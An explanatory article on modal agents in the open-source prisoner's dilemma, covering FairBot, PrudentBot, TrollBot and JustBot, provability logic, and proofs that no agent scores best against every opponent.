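# Why no modal agent is best against every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma

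## What is a modal agent, and how is a match between two of them decided?

A modal agent is an idealised computer program that plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's source code. It chooses its move by checking which statements about the opponent have a mathematical proof. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) introduced these agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and showed that some of them cooperate with one another without letting a defector exploit them. They also looked for a modal agent that does best against every opponent, but met obstacles with several ways of defining this precisely.

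In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. In the one-shot version they choose only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round. The numbers below are the payoffs to the player on the left.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 |

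Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated.

In 1988, J. V. Howard spelled out an old argument for cooperating anyway. If both players are perfectly rational and face the same situation, they will make the same choice. They will then get 2 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Decision theorists dispute whether similarity alone is enough to support it, and Barasz and colleagues instead make the stronger assumption that each player can predict the other.

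In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, each person submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and returns C or D, and each person collects their program's payoff. The argument for defecting no longer shows that defecting is best, because the opponent's move can now depend on the code it reads. A program that always defects may get defection back from an opponent that would have cooperated with a different program.

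### Simulation and code matching

An obvious program to submit would run the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copy the resulting move. If two such programs play each other, neither returns a move, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever.

One could decide a match without running the programs, by looking for pairs of moves that fit both programs' rules. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge tried an approach of this kind in 2011. It does not always tell a program what to do, because the number of fitting pairs varies. If each program copies the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one program copies and the other does the opposite, no pair fits.

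Code matching avoids the regress. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison because a program can contain a full description of itself, through a trick known as quining. CliqueBot is *unexploitable*, which means no opponent ever defects against it while it cooperates. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that two people who both submit CliqueBot are in equilibrium. If either switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the one who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

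CliqueBot cooperates with very few programs, though. Howard and R. Preston McAfee both came up with it in the 1980s, Howard in BASIC and McAfee as a formula in the theory of computable functions. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, observes that the two programs would have defected against each other. Arbital's *Modal combat* notes that even a stray comment in the code ends cooperation. A CliqueBot with a list of approved programs does somewhat better, but its programmer has to foresee every worthwhile partner.

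### Proof in place of simulation

Barasz and colleagues let an agent's move depend on what can be proved about its opponent. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so the claim that X cooperates with Y can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which may or may not be provable in PA.

Barasz and colleagues treat the agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent X cooperates with Y if X's formula is true when Y's code number is substituted into it. No program has to run, so a match can't go on forever. However, these agents can't be run as programs, because settling whether a proof exists may mean searching through infinitely many candidates. Finite versions search all proofs up to some length N, and Barasz and colleagues hold that their theorems carry over to these versions when the limits are large enough.

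□φ means that PA proves φ, and ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA proves a falsehood and is therefore inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. Anyone who believes that PA is consistent can add ¬□⊥ as a new axiom, which gives a stronger system, PA+1.

PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either. It is inconsistent exactly if PA proves □⊥, so its consistency is the statement ¬□□⊥. Adding that statement to PA+1 gives PA+2. In general, PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. This axiom is written ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front.

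The difference between PA and PA+1 matters even for trivial agents. PA proves that DefectBot always defects. But PA does not prove "there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates", because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so it also proves the quoted statement.

The last ingredient is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if PA proves □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true", then PA also proves φ. So PA proves this conditional only for those φ that it proves anyway. For example, when φ is ⊥, the conditional becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which means that PA is consistent, and PA does not prove this.

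### The four basic agents

| Agent | Cooperates with X exactly when |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| FairBot | PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot |
| PrudentBot | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot |

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does too, so it can't be exploited as long as PA proves only true things. Vladimir Slepnev showed that FairBot cooperates with itself, although mutual defection also looks consistent at first. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, and FairBot cooperates.

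The argument also works for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Then □A implies B and □B implies A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies A and B. By Löb's theorem, both are provable, so the two programs cooperate. A FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with a FairBot written as McAfee's kind of formula.

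The outcome is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot cooperates when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only when there is none. Such a proof can lead to further proofs, but it is hard to prove in PA that no proof exists.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong post that announced the preprint, LaVictoire argued that this is a flaw rather than decent behaviour, because anything in nature that does not predict your actions counts as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and an agent should not make concessions to rocks for not having fallen on it. PrudentBot fixes the flaw with its condition about DefectBot. It defects against an opponent that cooperates even with DefectBot, since such an opponent would probably cooperate regardless.

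### The general definition

FairBot asks one thing, how the opponent plays against FairBot itself. PrudentBot also asks how the opponent plays against DefectBot, which serves as a *third party*: a simpler agent that PrudentBot uses to test how the opponent treats others. Modal agents in general follow this pattern. An agent X is a modal agent if there are a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Y_N and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z,

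X(Z) = C exactly when φ( Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Y_N) = C ).

The formula may contain "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and boxes, and every variable must be inside a box. Logicians call such a formula *fully modalized*. X therefore responds only to what PA proves about the opponent's actions. For FairBot the formula is □p, where p stands for "the opponent cooperates with me". For PrudentBot it is □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where q stands for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". The condition ¬□⊥ inside the second box turns provability in PA into provability in PA+1.

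One agent is "simpler" than another if it has a lower rank. Agents that use no third parties, such as CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, have rank 0. An agent of rank k may use only third parties of lower rank, so PrudentBot has rank 1. Without this rule, two agents could each use the other as a third party, which would make their definitions circular.

CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent always plays the same way against two opponents that PA proves to behave alike, but CliqueBot can play differently against them if their source code differs.

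### Evaluation by height

Gödel–Löb provability logic, the logic of the box, makes it possible to find the result of a match without searching for proofs in PA, which would be hopeless. According to *A primer on provability logic*, this logic proves exactly those modal formulas that PA proves under every way of filling in the variables, and a computer can always decide whether it proves a given formula. The general decision problem is hard, but Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, another Google engineer, wrote a program fast enough to check the examples in the 2014 paper.

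The method also works by hand. It uses stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the number of a stage is called its *height*. Every statement is either true or false at each height. Ordinary connectives work as usual within a height, and □φ is true at a height exactly when φ is true at every lower one.

No height is below 0, so □φ is true at height 0 for every φ, even ⊥. □⊥ is false from height 1 up, because ⊥ is false at height 0. By the same rule, □□⊥ is true only at heights 0 and 1, and □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the heights below n.

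The columns are a special case of what logicians call Kripke frames. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a LessWrong post on this technique, likens the levels to layers of imagination. The top level is base reality, the next is one player imagining the opponent, and the one below that is the player imagining the opponent imagining the player.

Take FairBot against a second FairBot. Each cooperates at a height if the other has cooperated at every lower height.

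| Height | First FairBot | Second FairBot | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | no lower heights, so the condition holds trivially |
| 1 | C | C | both cooperated at 0 |
| 2 | C | C | both cooperated at 0 and 1 |
| every later height | C | C | both cooperated at every lower height |

The table gives the same answer as Löb's theorem. Against DefectBot the first row looks strange.

| Height | FairBot | DefectBot | Why FairBot plays this |
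|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | no lower heights, so the condition holds trivially |
| 1 | D | D | DefectBot defected at 0 |
| 2 | D | D | DefectBot defected at 0 and 1 |
| every later height | D | D | DefectBot defected at every lower height |

The actual result of a match is the value that holds at all sufficiently large heights, so FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates at height 0 because that height represents the case that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

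PrudentBot uses PA+1 because of that one misleading row. If it instead required a proof in PA that the opponent defects against DefectBot, it would, like FairBot, cooperate with DefectBot at height 0 and defect from height 1 up. Two copies of this weaker PrudentBot would defect against each other from height 1 up, because each cooperates with DefectBot at height 0. PA+1 ignores height 0, so FairBot and the real PrudentBot both pass the test, and the real PrudentBot cooperates with itself at every height.

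Against CooperateBot, the table takes a little longer to settle. PrudentBot cooperates at height 0 because there are no lower heights to check. It also cooperates at height 1, because CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot at height 0 and the DefectBot condition does not apply there. At height 2, the DefectBot condition covers height 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects at height 2 and above.

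Three facts about these tables carry the arguments about the best agent.

**An agent's move at a given height depends only on its opponents' moves at lower heights**, because every variable must be inside a box. The earlier rows of a table therefore determine each new row, so two modal agents always have exactly one result, unlike the programs that copy each other's moves. If the agents use third parties, the table needs extra columns for the matches against them, but the number of columns stays finite because ranks fall with each step.

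**Every match settles to a constant value.** *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a short proof. Once φ has been false at some height, □φ is false at every greater height, so □φ can switch at most once, from true to false. An agent's move combines finitely many boxed formulas using "and", "or" and "not", so it can change only finitely many times. This holds whatever the opponent does at each height, even if the opponent is not a modal agent.

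PA proves a statement about a match between modal agents exactly when the statement is true at every height. The axioms that PA+n adds are equivalent to ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is true at exactly the heights from n up, so PA+n proves a statement exactly when it is true at all of those heights. For example, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. This also explains why large heights give the real result. If the result is the same at all heights from n up, then PA+n proves it, and PA+n proves only truths provided that PA does.

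Heights also show why PrudentBot needs a third party. Suppose that an agent X of rank 0 and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so X cooperates with FairBot at every height, and FairBot therefore cooperates with X at every height. This makes FairBot's column against X identical to CooperateBot's. An agent without third parties responds only to that column, so X also cooperates with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved in general that no modal agent without a third party can both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

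Here are the settled payoffs among the four basic agents, to the agent on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every column PrudentBot has the highest payoff or shares it. With only these four opponents around, it would be a best agent.

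### Where the work came from

Most of the theory took shape in April 2013 at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history based on conversations with the contributors, the question of a best agent came up before the workshop. Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, had been working on an agent named Masquerade, his attempt to formalise a decision theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Slepnev insisted that the work needed optimality results. LaVictoire proposed a definition of optimality in September 2012, and in October he noticed that Masquerade failed it.

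At the workshop, changes to Masquerade led to the concept of a modal agent, and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, came up with PrudentBot near the end. LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June 2013. That December, Benja Fallenstein found and fixed a gap in the proof that the outcome of a match depends only on the two agents' formulas. The finished paper appeared in January 2014. It still did not meet Slepnev's demand, since it has a section on the obstacles to an optimality theorem but no such theorem.

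## What would "best" mean, and why can no program be best against all programs?

Proving the optimality theorem that Slepnev wanted requires a definition of the best agent. The choice of definition matters little among the four basic agents, because PrudentBot beats or ties the others on almost any definition. Once other programs are included, which agent is best depends on the definition.

### Ways to define "best"

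Under the most demanding definition, a best program would get, against every opponent, the highest score that any program gets against that opponent. PrudentBot gets the highest possible score against each of the four basic agents.

We can also compare programs two at a time. One program *dominates* another if it scores at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Arbital states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which is true as long as the only opponents are the four basic agents. We could then call a program best if it dominates every rival. This is almost the same as the first definition, because a program that dominates every rival also gets the highest score against each opponent. The definitions differ only when rivals have identical scores against every opponent, since neither can dominate the other. Dominance is still useful because it can rank two programs when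 neither is best.

Another approach is to list desirable properties. Arbital gives three: the program never cooperates with a defector, it reaches mutual cooperation whenever possible, and it exploits its opponent whenever possible. The economist Ken Binmore had earlier called for the third in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), writing that rational behaviour "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He compared a player without this capacity to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his own play was correct.

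The second and third virtues on the list conflict when the opponent is CooperateBot. Mutual cooperation and exploitation are both possible, so the second virtue requires cooperation while the third requires defection. Exploitation has the higher payoff, 3 instead of 2. A more serious problem is the word "possible", because the code of two programs determines both moves and so allows only one result for that pair. "Possible" therefore has to mean that some other program would have got a better result from the same opponent, which brings back the comparison with rivals. Only the first virtue avoids this comparison, since a program is unexploitable exactly if it scores at least 1 against every opponent, whatever other programs score.

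One can also rank programs by their average score over a stated mix of opponents, in which case the ranking depends on the mix.

Equilibrium, mentioned earlier with CliqueBot, cannot replace any of these definitions, because it requires only that a program do as well as possible against one particular partner. It also allows many outcomes. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) considers games in which each player picks a machine that reads the other's description, and finds that every "enforceable" outcome is an equilibrium outcome. An outcome is enforceable if each player has a move that would limit the other to at most the payoff the other gets in that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both enforceable, so two DefectBots are in equilibrium, as are two CliqueBots.

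### The repeated game and the unknown opponent

A well-known result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma is similar to what Slepnev asked about. In this game, the players meet for many rounds and remember each other's moves, but they do not see each other's strategies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that if future rounds matter enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does.

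Two opponents are enough to prove that no strategy is best against every opponent. The first always defects, and the best reply is to defect in every round. The second cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects forever. Suppose each round counts w times as much as the round before it, where w is less than 1. Always cooperating with the second opponent earns 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, which is 2/(1 − w). Defecting in the first round earns 3, followed by at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most 3 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation earns more whenever w is above ½. In that case, the best first move is to defect against the first opponent and cooperate with the second, but a strategy has to make its first move before it can learn which one it faces.

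A program that could read its opponent's code beforehand would know to open by defecting against the first opponent and cooperating with the second. Axelrod's proof therefore does not apply to the open-source game.

Knowing the opponent does not solve every problem in the repeated game, however. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* builds on earlier work that modelled players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best reply that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, always can. Nachbar and Zame found that if the players are themselves Turing machines, some of the strategies they can play have no best reply that any Turing machine can play.

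In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can score only 0, 1, 2 or 3, so for each opponent there is a highest score that some program gets. The question is whether a single program can get the highest score against every opponent.

### An opponent that punishes one program

No program can be best against all programs. For any program X, we can write a second program, X's *punisher*, that reads its opponent's code, defects if that code is identical to X's, and otherwise cooperates. The punisher stores X's code as text, so it doesn't need quining or proof search, and it always returns a move. When the agents are formulas of arithmetic, the same construction works with code numbers in place of text.

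X's punisher defects against X, so X scores 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. DefectBot scores 3 against the same opponent. If X is DefectBot, a DefectBot with an added comment in its code scores 3. Either way, X falls at least 2 points short of the highest score. Since X could be any program, no program gets the highest score against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give this argument in one sentence at the start of their discussion of optimality.

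X may read the punisher's code, correctly predict that the punisher will defect, and defect in return, which is the better of its two moves. It still scores only 1, because the punisher responds to X's code, which X cannot change during the match. More information, better reasoning or more computing power would not raise X's score.

The punisher of a program X defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so X scores 0 or 1 against it while every other program scores 2 or 3. Given any two different programs, each therefore outscores the other against the other's punisher, so no program dominates any other. For example, PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot, because PrudentBot scores 1 against PrudentBot's punisher and FairBot scores 2. Likewise, DefectBot does not dominate even CooperateBot.

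This also defeats the weaker definition that a program is best if no other program dominates it. When every program may enter, that definition is trivial because every program meets it, even CooperateBot, while requiring a program to dominate every rival is vacuous because no program does. Barasz and colleagues want a definition of optimality that is neither vacuous nor trivial.

Adding a comment to X's code gives a program that behaves exactly as X does, and X's punisher cooperates with it. But the altered program has a punisher of its own. The result also holds without opponents that single out one program. Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent can reward or punish any feature of another's code, however arbitrary. Suppose one opponent cooperates only with programs whose code has an even number of characters, and another only with programs whose code has an odd number. An even-length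 DefectBot scores 3 against the first, and an odd-length DefectBot scores 3 against the second. Every program has an even or odd length, so it scores at most 1 against one of the two opponents. As in Axelrod's proof, no single player can do best against both of two fixed opponents, although here the player can read both opponents' code in full.

The more serious objection is that nobody would submit such opponents. That may well be true, but anyone who makes this objection has to say which programs to leave out of the contest, and the definition of "best" will depend on the answer.

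### Earlier results on players as machines

Barasz and colleagues say the obstacles they meet resemble older impossibility results about Turing machines that read each other's code. Those results are related to the punisher argument but use a different idea of what a rational player does.

Binmore complained that game theorists could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games with several stages, each with a serious claim to be right. He proposed to model the players as Turing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their full descriptions, before play begins. Each machine tries to choose rationally by simulating the other's reasoning, but the other is simulating it in turn, so the simulation never ends. Binmore took this regress to show that perfect rationality is unattainable. The second part of *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) explored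 what modeling rational players as computing machines involves. Binmore regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational and did not think that exchanging codes justified it.

In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990), Luca Anderlini supposed that Turing machines receive all the relevant information as input and then play a game. He proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The result holds even when every machine under consideration is an economic optimiser, so it does not depend on perverse opponents. Anderlini attributes it to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational, in a suitable sense of the word.

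Rubinstein, who draws on Binmore and Anderlini, shows how such a proof can work and how much it depends on the game. In his version, a machine reads its opponent's description and returns a move. The machine might run forever, so each player also has a default move that applies if no answer arrives, an assumption Rubinstein admits is arbitrary. His main example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

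| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both defaults are b. Player 1 can then submit a machine that computes its opponent's move against it and plays the same move. If the opponent never returns a move, neither does the copier, and both players get the default, b. The copier therefore always makes the best reply to its opponent's move.

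Now suppose that player 1's default is a and player 2's is b. For any machine M that player 1 submits, player 2 can submit a machine that works out M's move against it and plays the other one. If M never returns a move, player 2's machine never finishes working it out, so both players fall back on their defaults, which do not match. So no machine can make the best reply to every opponent. Rubinstein shows more generally that a machine that always makes the best reply does exist when the two defaults form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only their own move.

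He also notes that such a machine exists in any game where one move is best whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, that machine is DefectBot. DefectBot always makes the best reply to its opponent's move, yet it gets only 1 against FairBot, while another FairBot gets 2. Rubinstein distinguishes rationality in the choice of a move from rationality in the choice of a machine. The search for a best agent in the open-source prisoner's dilemma concerns the choice of a machine. An impossibility result about replies to moves, like Anderlini's, cannot settle it, because in this game defection is the best reply to either move.

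In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, David Canning (1992) considers two agents whose algorithms are common knowledge, so that each knows both algorithms, knows that the other knows them, and so on. He shows that the agents can act rationally, and that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, if we consider only a natural class of solvable games and only opponents whose algorithms are themselves rational. Rational play is also possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

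In Rubinstein's example, the obstacle is computation. M fails because its opponent can run M's calculation and then act so that the answer is wrong. The punisher only compares two texts, without calculating what X will do, so it would defeat even an X that could predict everything. Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much about the limits of real decision-makers from the lack of an always-rational machine, and he finds ordinary limits on time, memory and observation more interesting.

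### JustBot and the choice of opponents

Canning's result is a reason to restrict the opponents, and restricting them to modal agents is attractive because modal agents respond only to behaviour. Barasz and colleagues show one drawback of this restriction with an agent called JustBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

FairBot and JustBot both cooperate with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent, and PA proves that they do. A proof that X cooperates with FairBot guarantees that X will not exploit FairBot, but it does not directly show how X treats JustBot.

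FairBot-only is a program that cooperates with an opponent whose code is identical to FairBot's and defects against everyone else. PA can prove that FairBot-only cooperates with FairBot, since the proof only requires comparing two finite texts. FairBot and JustBot therefore both cooperate with it. It cooperates with FairBot but defects against JustBot, so JustBot scores 0.

A second program, JustBot-only, cooperates only with JustBot's code. It defects against FairBot, so there is no proof that it cooperates with FairBot, and both FairBot and JustBot defect against it. JustBot scores 3 this time because JustBot-only cooperates with it.

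| | FairBot-only | JustBot-only |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 |
| **JustBot** | 0 | 3 |

How FairBot and JustBot compare in the table depends on the definition of "best". Neither agent dominates the other, and their average scores over these two opponents are equal. But unlike JustBot, FairBot is unexploitable, so anyone who puts safety first will prefer it.

This reason for preferring FairBot disappears when all opponents are modal agents, because no modal agent exploits JustBot. Suppose a modal agent M did, defecting while JustBot cooperated. FairBot makes the same move against M as JustBot does, so it would cooperate too. PA proves that FairBot and JustBot behave alike, and a modal agent cannot treat two such agents differently, so M would also defect against FairBot. M would then have exploited FairBot, which is impossible as long as PA proves only truths.

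JustBot is therefore exploitable when all programs may take part, but not when only modal agents may. The other definitions of "best" depend just as much on which opponents are allowed. Against modal agents, FairBot and JustBot get the same score in every match, so they tie on dominance, on the highest score against each opponent, and on any average. Under any definition that uses only these scores, either both agents are best or neither is, even though a program of a few lines can exploit JustBot.

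How much this matters depends on which opponents an agent is likely to face. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be "good enough" in practice. They expect agents to meet opponents that ignore predictions, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and opponents that respond sensibly to predictions, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They do not expect agents to meet naturally occurring versions of JustBot or of TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. But they do not formally define which agents are natural, and without such a definition their suggestion cannot be proved.

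Restricting the contest to modal agents excludes the punisher. X's punisher defects against X but cooperates with a copy of X that has an extra comment, and no modal agent can treat two agents differently when they behave identically. The punisher argument therefore doesn't rule out a best agent among modal agents. Ruling one out requires an opponent that tells agents apart by what they do.

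## Why does every modal agent do worse than some other against some opponent?

No modal agent is best against both DefectBot and TrollBot, which are themselves modal agents. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot.

DefectBot always defects, so an agent X scores 1 against it by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If X defects, the statement "X cooperates with DefectBot" is false. The theory assumes that PA proves only true statements, so PA does not prove this one. TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that statement, so TrollBot defects and X scores at most 1 against it. Therefore no agent can score 1 against DefectBot and more than 1 against TrollBot.

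### How much an agent can get from TrollBot

CooperateBot does better against TrollBot, getting 2 instead of 1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and CooperateBot cooperates back.

An agent can even get 3, the highest payoff in the game. To do so it must provably cooperate with DefectBot and yet defect against TrollBot. The following agent, A, does both:

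A(X) = C exactly when □⊥ or not □[X(A) = C].

Apart from the □⊥, A does the opposite of FairBot, cooperating unless PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. At each height, TrollBot's move depends on what A did against DefectBot at lower heights, and A's move against TrollBot depends on what TrollBot did at lower heights.

| Height | A against DefectBot | TrollBot against A | A against TrollBot |
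|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | D |
| every later height | C | C | D |

At height 0, □⊥ is true, so A cooperates with everyone. From height 1 up, □⊥ is false and A follows the other half of its rule. DefectBot defected at height 0, so A keeps cooperating with it. TrollBot cooperated at height 0 and keeps cooperating because A cooperates with DefectBot at every height. A therefore defects against TrollBot and scores 3.

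The □⊥ looks like a technicality, since in reality PA is consistent and □⊥ is false. Without it, A would score 0.

| Height | A without □⊥, against DefectBot | TrollBot against it | It against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | D |
| 1 | C | D | D |
| 2 | C | D | C |
| every later height | C | D | C |

This version of A actually cooperates with DefectBot, but it defects at height 0, so PA does not prove that it cooperates. Without that proof, TrollBot defects against A. A therefore gets a lower payoff against DefectBot than it would by defecting, and it does not gain TrollBot's cooperation.

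Here are the scores against the two opponents.

| | Against DefectBot | Against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 2 |
| **A** | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 |

The last three agents defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them, and they defect back. A is a poor agent by most standards, since DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all defect against it while it cooperates. But A scores higher against TrollBot than any agent that defects against DefectBot can. In a field of only DefectBots and TrollBots, A earns more per match than PrudentBot when more than a third of the field are TrollBots.

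### How far the short proof reaches

The proof assumes only that X either cooperates or defects against DefectBot, so it covers every program, modal or not. It also covers programs that can actually run, because a TrollBot that searches only for proofs up to some fixed length will still find no proof of a false statement, and it will quickly find the proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

This result is stronger than the punisher argument, which needs a new opponent for each program. Here the two opponents are fixed, and no program does best against both TrollBot and DefectBot. The same is true of the opponents that check whether a program's code has an even or odd length, but they respond to an irrelevant feature of the text. TrollBot responds only to behaviour, which is all that a modal agent can respond to.

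Arbital uses TrollBot to answer the slightly different question of whether a single unexploitable agent could reach cooperation with every opponent that cooperates with at least one agent. No agent can. TrollBot is such an opponent because it cooperates with CooperateBot, but it cooperates only with agents that cooperate with DefectBot, and DefectBot exploits all of those. TrollBot does not cooperate with itself, which Arbital leaves to the reader to work out. It cooperates with DefectBot at height 0 and defects from height 1 up, so it cooperates with itself at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 up.

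Leaving DefectBot out of the contest would not make it possible for one agent to do best against every opponent. An agent would lose nothing directly by cooperating with DefectBot, since it would never play it, but TrollBot's and PrudentBot's moves would still depend on how the agent plays against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with X only if PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, while TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. No agent can meet both conditions unless PA+1 is inconsistent. The highest possible score against PrudentBot is 2, because PrudentBot is unexploitable, and FairBot gets that score. So no agent can get the highest score against both PrudentBot and TrollBot.

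### Any two agents that play differently

TrollBot separates agents by how they treat DefectBot. The 2014 paper states more generally that if two modal agents move differently against some modal agent, then some modal opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. It gives TrollBot as an example but no proof. The claim has a short proof using heights.

Let X and Y be modal agents that play differently against some modal agent W. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Every match between modal agents settles to a constant value, so there is a number n such that X cooperates with W and Y defects at every height from n up. PA+n proves exactly the statements that are true at all those heights, so it proves that X cooperates with W and that Y defects against W.

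Now define two opponents, R and S, where V stands for whichever agent they face:

R(V) = C exactly when □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → V(W) = C)

S(V) = C exactly when □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → V(W) = D)

R cooperates with V exactly when PA+n proves that V cooperates with W, and S cooperates with V exactly when PA+n proves that V defects against W. Both R and S are modal agents, because the only variable in each formula is inside a box and W, the third party they use, is a modal agent. Their rank is one higher than W's.

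PA+n proves that X cooperates with W, so R cooperates with X. Y defects against W, and PA+n proves only true statements, so it does not prove that Y cooperates with W, and R defects against Y. The same reasoning applies to S with the moves exchanged.

| | Against R | Against S |
|---|---|---|
| **X**, which cooperates with W | R cooperates: X scores 2 or 3 | S defects: X scores 0 or 1 |
| **Y**, which defects against W | R defects: Y scores 0 or 1 | S cooperates: Y scores 2 or 3 |

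An agent's worst score against a cooperating opponent, 2, is higher than its best score against a defecting opponent, 1. So whatever X and Y do, X outscores Y against R, and Y outscores X against S. Therefore neither dominates the other.

TrollBot is the opponent R for W = DefectBot and n = 0, and JustBot is R for W = FairBot and n = 0. The proof needs larger values of n because some differences in behaviour only appear at greater heights. For example, CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, while FairBot defects against DefectBot. With n = 0, S would cooperate with agents that PA proves defect against DefectBot. But FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at height 0, so PA does not prove that it defects, and S would defect against both FairBot and CooperateBot. With n = 1, S ignores height 0 and cooperates with FairBot but not with CooperateBot.

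### Agents that make the same moves

The claim does not cover two agents that make the same real moves against every modal agent. Such agents can still differ at low heights, which lets an opponent treat them differently.

The agent with the formula □⊥ cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. In reality, it defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. But it cooperates at height 0, so PA does not prove that it ever defects. Suppose an opponent cooperates with an agent V exactly when PA proves that V defects against CooperateBot. This opponent cooperates with DefectBot, which scores 3, and defects against the □⊥ agent, which scores 1.

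The general construction replaces PA+n by a condition that singles out one height. The formula □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ᵏ⊥ is true at height k and nowhere else. An opponent that cooperates with V exactly when

□((□ᵏ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ᵏ⊥) → V(W) = C)

therefore cooperates with V exactly when V cooperates with W at height k. Replacing the last C by D gives an opponent that cooperates exactly when V defects at that height. So if X and Y differ against some modal agent at even one height, there is an opponent that favours X and another that favours Y.

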